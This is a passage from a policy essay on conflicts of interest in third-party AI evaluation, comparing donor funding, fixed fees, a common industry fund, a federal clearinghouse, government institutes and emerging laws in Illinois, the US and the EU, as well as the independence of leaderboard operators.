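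Other evaluators can use these figures to check whether the donations influenced Transluce. If they did, Transluce should rate Anthropic's models more favorably than OpenAI's, and another evaluator could repeat its published tests on both. None of the leaderboard operators described earlier gives a comparable breakdown. Transluce would also lose about a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving. They give as individuals and are unlikely to all stop because of one report, but a large fall in the value of Anthropic's shares could affect many of them at once.

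Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, but refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome. It argues that evaluators need proper pay and that this is the best available arrangement until the industry develops a better one. The forum's letter would also permit such a fee.

A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable finding only within a single contract. Suppose an evaluator earns a fixed $1 million per assessment and hopes for five more from the same company. If a harsh report lowers the chance of getting each one from 90% to 40%, the evaluator loses $2.5 million on average. METR has no such fees to lose, but it could still lose the access it needs to do this work.

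Some professions require people with a conflict of interest to step back as well as disclose it. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let an expert with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. Under a similar rule, an evaluator in job talks with Anthropic could explain the data to colleagues but not help decide the conclusions. This would be hard for a team as small as METR's, but it would protect readers even when they can't see the evidence.

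Disclosing conflicts of interest, without other safeguards, works best when readers can check the evaluator's work. If an evaluator publishes its test questions, the model's answers and the scores, anyone who distrusts it can repeat the test, and a declared conflict gives them a reason to. If the developer has redacted most of the key evidence, readers can only decide how much to trust the evaluator. Knowing about a conflict then makes them less confident in the result but doesn't help them work out the right one.

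Evaluators could at least disclose the same things in the same way. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a structured format for reporting an evaluation's main claims and the justification for each. Most of the existing rules it reviewed give little guidance on rigorous reporting. A standard form would not reveal false answers, but it would make omissions easier to notice, since readers are more likely to spot a blank next to "recent employment" than a missing sentence in a long report.

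### A common fund

Other proposals aim to remove conflicts of interest instead of requiring their disclosure. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each of the leading companies in 2025.

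An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum requirements for assessors, approve their methods and move each assessor to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. The scheme's main advantage is that an assessor that upset one company would still get work at others. Koivula and Tlaie cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees.

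Even so, if three companies paid $50 million each and a fourth paid $10 million, losing one of the large contributors would cut the fund's income by 31%. The contributions would also be small by current standards. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their arrangement. If Anthropic spent its whole share on evaluation, that would be at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggested.

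Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to bring together the founding members of their proposed fund and provide its first money. This is practical, since the forum already has a safety fund, but it would let the companies being tested shape the new fund from the start. The forum says developers use outside assessment at the times and depths most likely to be informative. A fund that chose the assessor but let the company decide when and how deeply to be tested would solve only part of the problem.

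The scheme also leaves the rules on publication to standards that nobody has written yet. The fund's assessors could therefore face the same redactions as METR, unless the companies agreed to limit redactions as a condition of joining.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a US government clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit.

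If the clearinghouse accredits five auditors and picks one at random for each audit, each auditor has a one-in-five chance of the next job, whatever its last report found, so it gains nothing by being lenient. Under the present system, the company can choose the most lenient of the five every time. Congress once asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar scheme for credit ratings, but clients still pay for their own ratings.

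The opt-in fee is the scheme's main weakness. A company can stay out if it expects a bad report, or leave after receiving one. It would lose business by staying out only if customers, insurers or governments made an audit a condition of doing business.

The shortage of qualified evaluators would also limit the scheme. If Bak-Coleman is right that existing evaluators are closely connected to AI companies, strict rules on past jobs and donors would exclude many of them. A clearinghouse could start with weaker rules and tighten them as new firms entered. The proposed fees are partly meant to attract such firms.

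Garcia and Siegel Singh also worry about the government's own independence. They argue that two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. They propose that private auditors do the testing under government supervision. But an agency that assigns the auditors could face the same political pressure as one that tests models.

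### Government institutes

A government could also do the scoring itself, as NIST does with face-recognition software and the French government does with chatbots. A publicly funded institute can survive without pleasing the companies it ranks and publish without a customer's permission.

However, a government may want its own country's companies to do well. For example, France has an interest in the success of the French developer Mistral, and the United States in that of OpenAI. Governments also buy AI systems and compete with one another over them. An institute could reduce the problem by publishing its questions after each round, or by having an institute in another country repeat the test.

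The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union, which cooperate on testing methods. Its *Best Practice* guide, published in July 2026, advises outside evaluators on tests that software can grade. It recommends, for example, that an evaluator who adjusts the prompts between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That would expose some of the selective choices that can raise a score. The guide covers how to choose and run a test, but not who appoints the evaluator or who pays.

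| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic can redact evidence and withdraw access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture is also a large customer |
| Apollo Research | The client | The client | The client can go elsewhere next time |
| Common fund | The fund | AI companies, in proportion to capital spending | A few large contributors could threaten to leave |
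| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Companies can stay out |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Political and national interests |

### What laws and agreements require

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

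Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, promised to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but anyone can check the objection against the accord's text.

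Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards the auditors may have to check.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and a code of practice sets out when they should use external evaluators. The AI Office is developing a way to score those evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to 19 expert organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a summary from October, says that evaluators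 should be free from managerial, financial or operational influence by the developer, though the AI Office may still change its views.

A score could work better than a pass or fail, since few evaluators have no ties at all. But the summary mentions only the developer's influence. If the final criteria also leave out rivals' influence, they will have the same gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1.

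An audit requirement can also fail because it covers too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Leaderboards and forecasting tournaments

None of these laws and agreements imposes independence rules on the operators of public leaderboards or forecasting tournaments. They impose safety duties on developers. Under them, Arena can sell evaluations to the companies it ranks, and Metaculus can score its own bots, without an outside audit. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessment expressly excludes "general model performance evaluations".

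Safety assessments rely on performance scores. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's progress largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation METR considered was that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest could reach the wrong conclusion if the benchmark scores are biased. The EU has a similar problem because it uses benchmarks to help decide which models count as a systemic risk, and its rules on external evaluators apply only to those models.

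Leaderboard operators could adopt AEF-1 voluntarily. The heads of Artificial Analysis and Vals AI signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity, although the letter is about evaluators who assess risks from inside a company. In the case of FrontierMath, AEF-1's disclosure clause would have required Epoch AI to reveal OpenAI's role when it published the first scores in November 2024, and a contract that forbade this would have violated the standard.

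The standard fits rankings less well, because it covers one developer at a time. When Scale AI scores a model from Meta, which owns part of Scale, the clause on control would require Scale to show that Meta does not control it. When Scale scores a Google model, Meta is only a competitor of the developer, so on Bak-Coleman's reading Scale would only have to disclose Meta's stake. But both models appear in the same ranking, and Meta gains as much from a lower score for Google as from a higher one for itself. A standard for leaderboards would need to treat an evaluator with ties to one developer as having a conflict of interest when it scores any model in the ranking.

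The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes extending outside scoring from safety tests to every benchmark score a company reports when it releases a model. An evaluator should be able to survive the loss of any one funder, and AI companies should have no seats on its board. Companies could give the evaluator their internal tests, which it would run on rival models without publishing the questions.

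This would make a test such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE much more informative, since readers would see how other companies' models did under the same settings. It would not remove OpenAI's advantage from having written the questions. It also would not cover most of what Arena and Metaculus do, because their rankings come from users' votes and real events, which an outside evaluator can't run again. Somebody would have to check those operators' records of votes, private tests and rulings instead.
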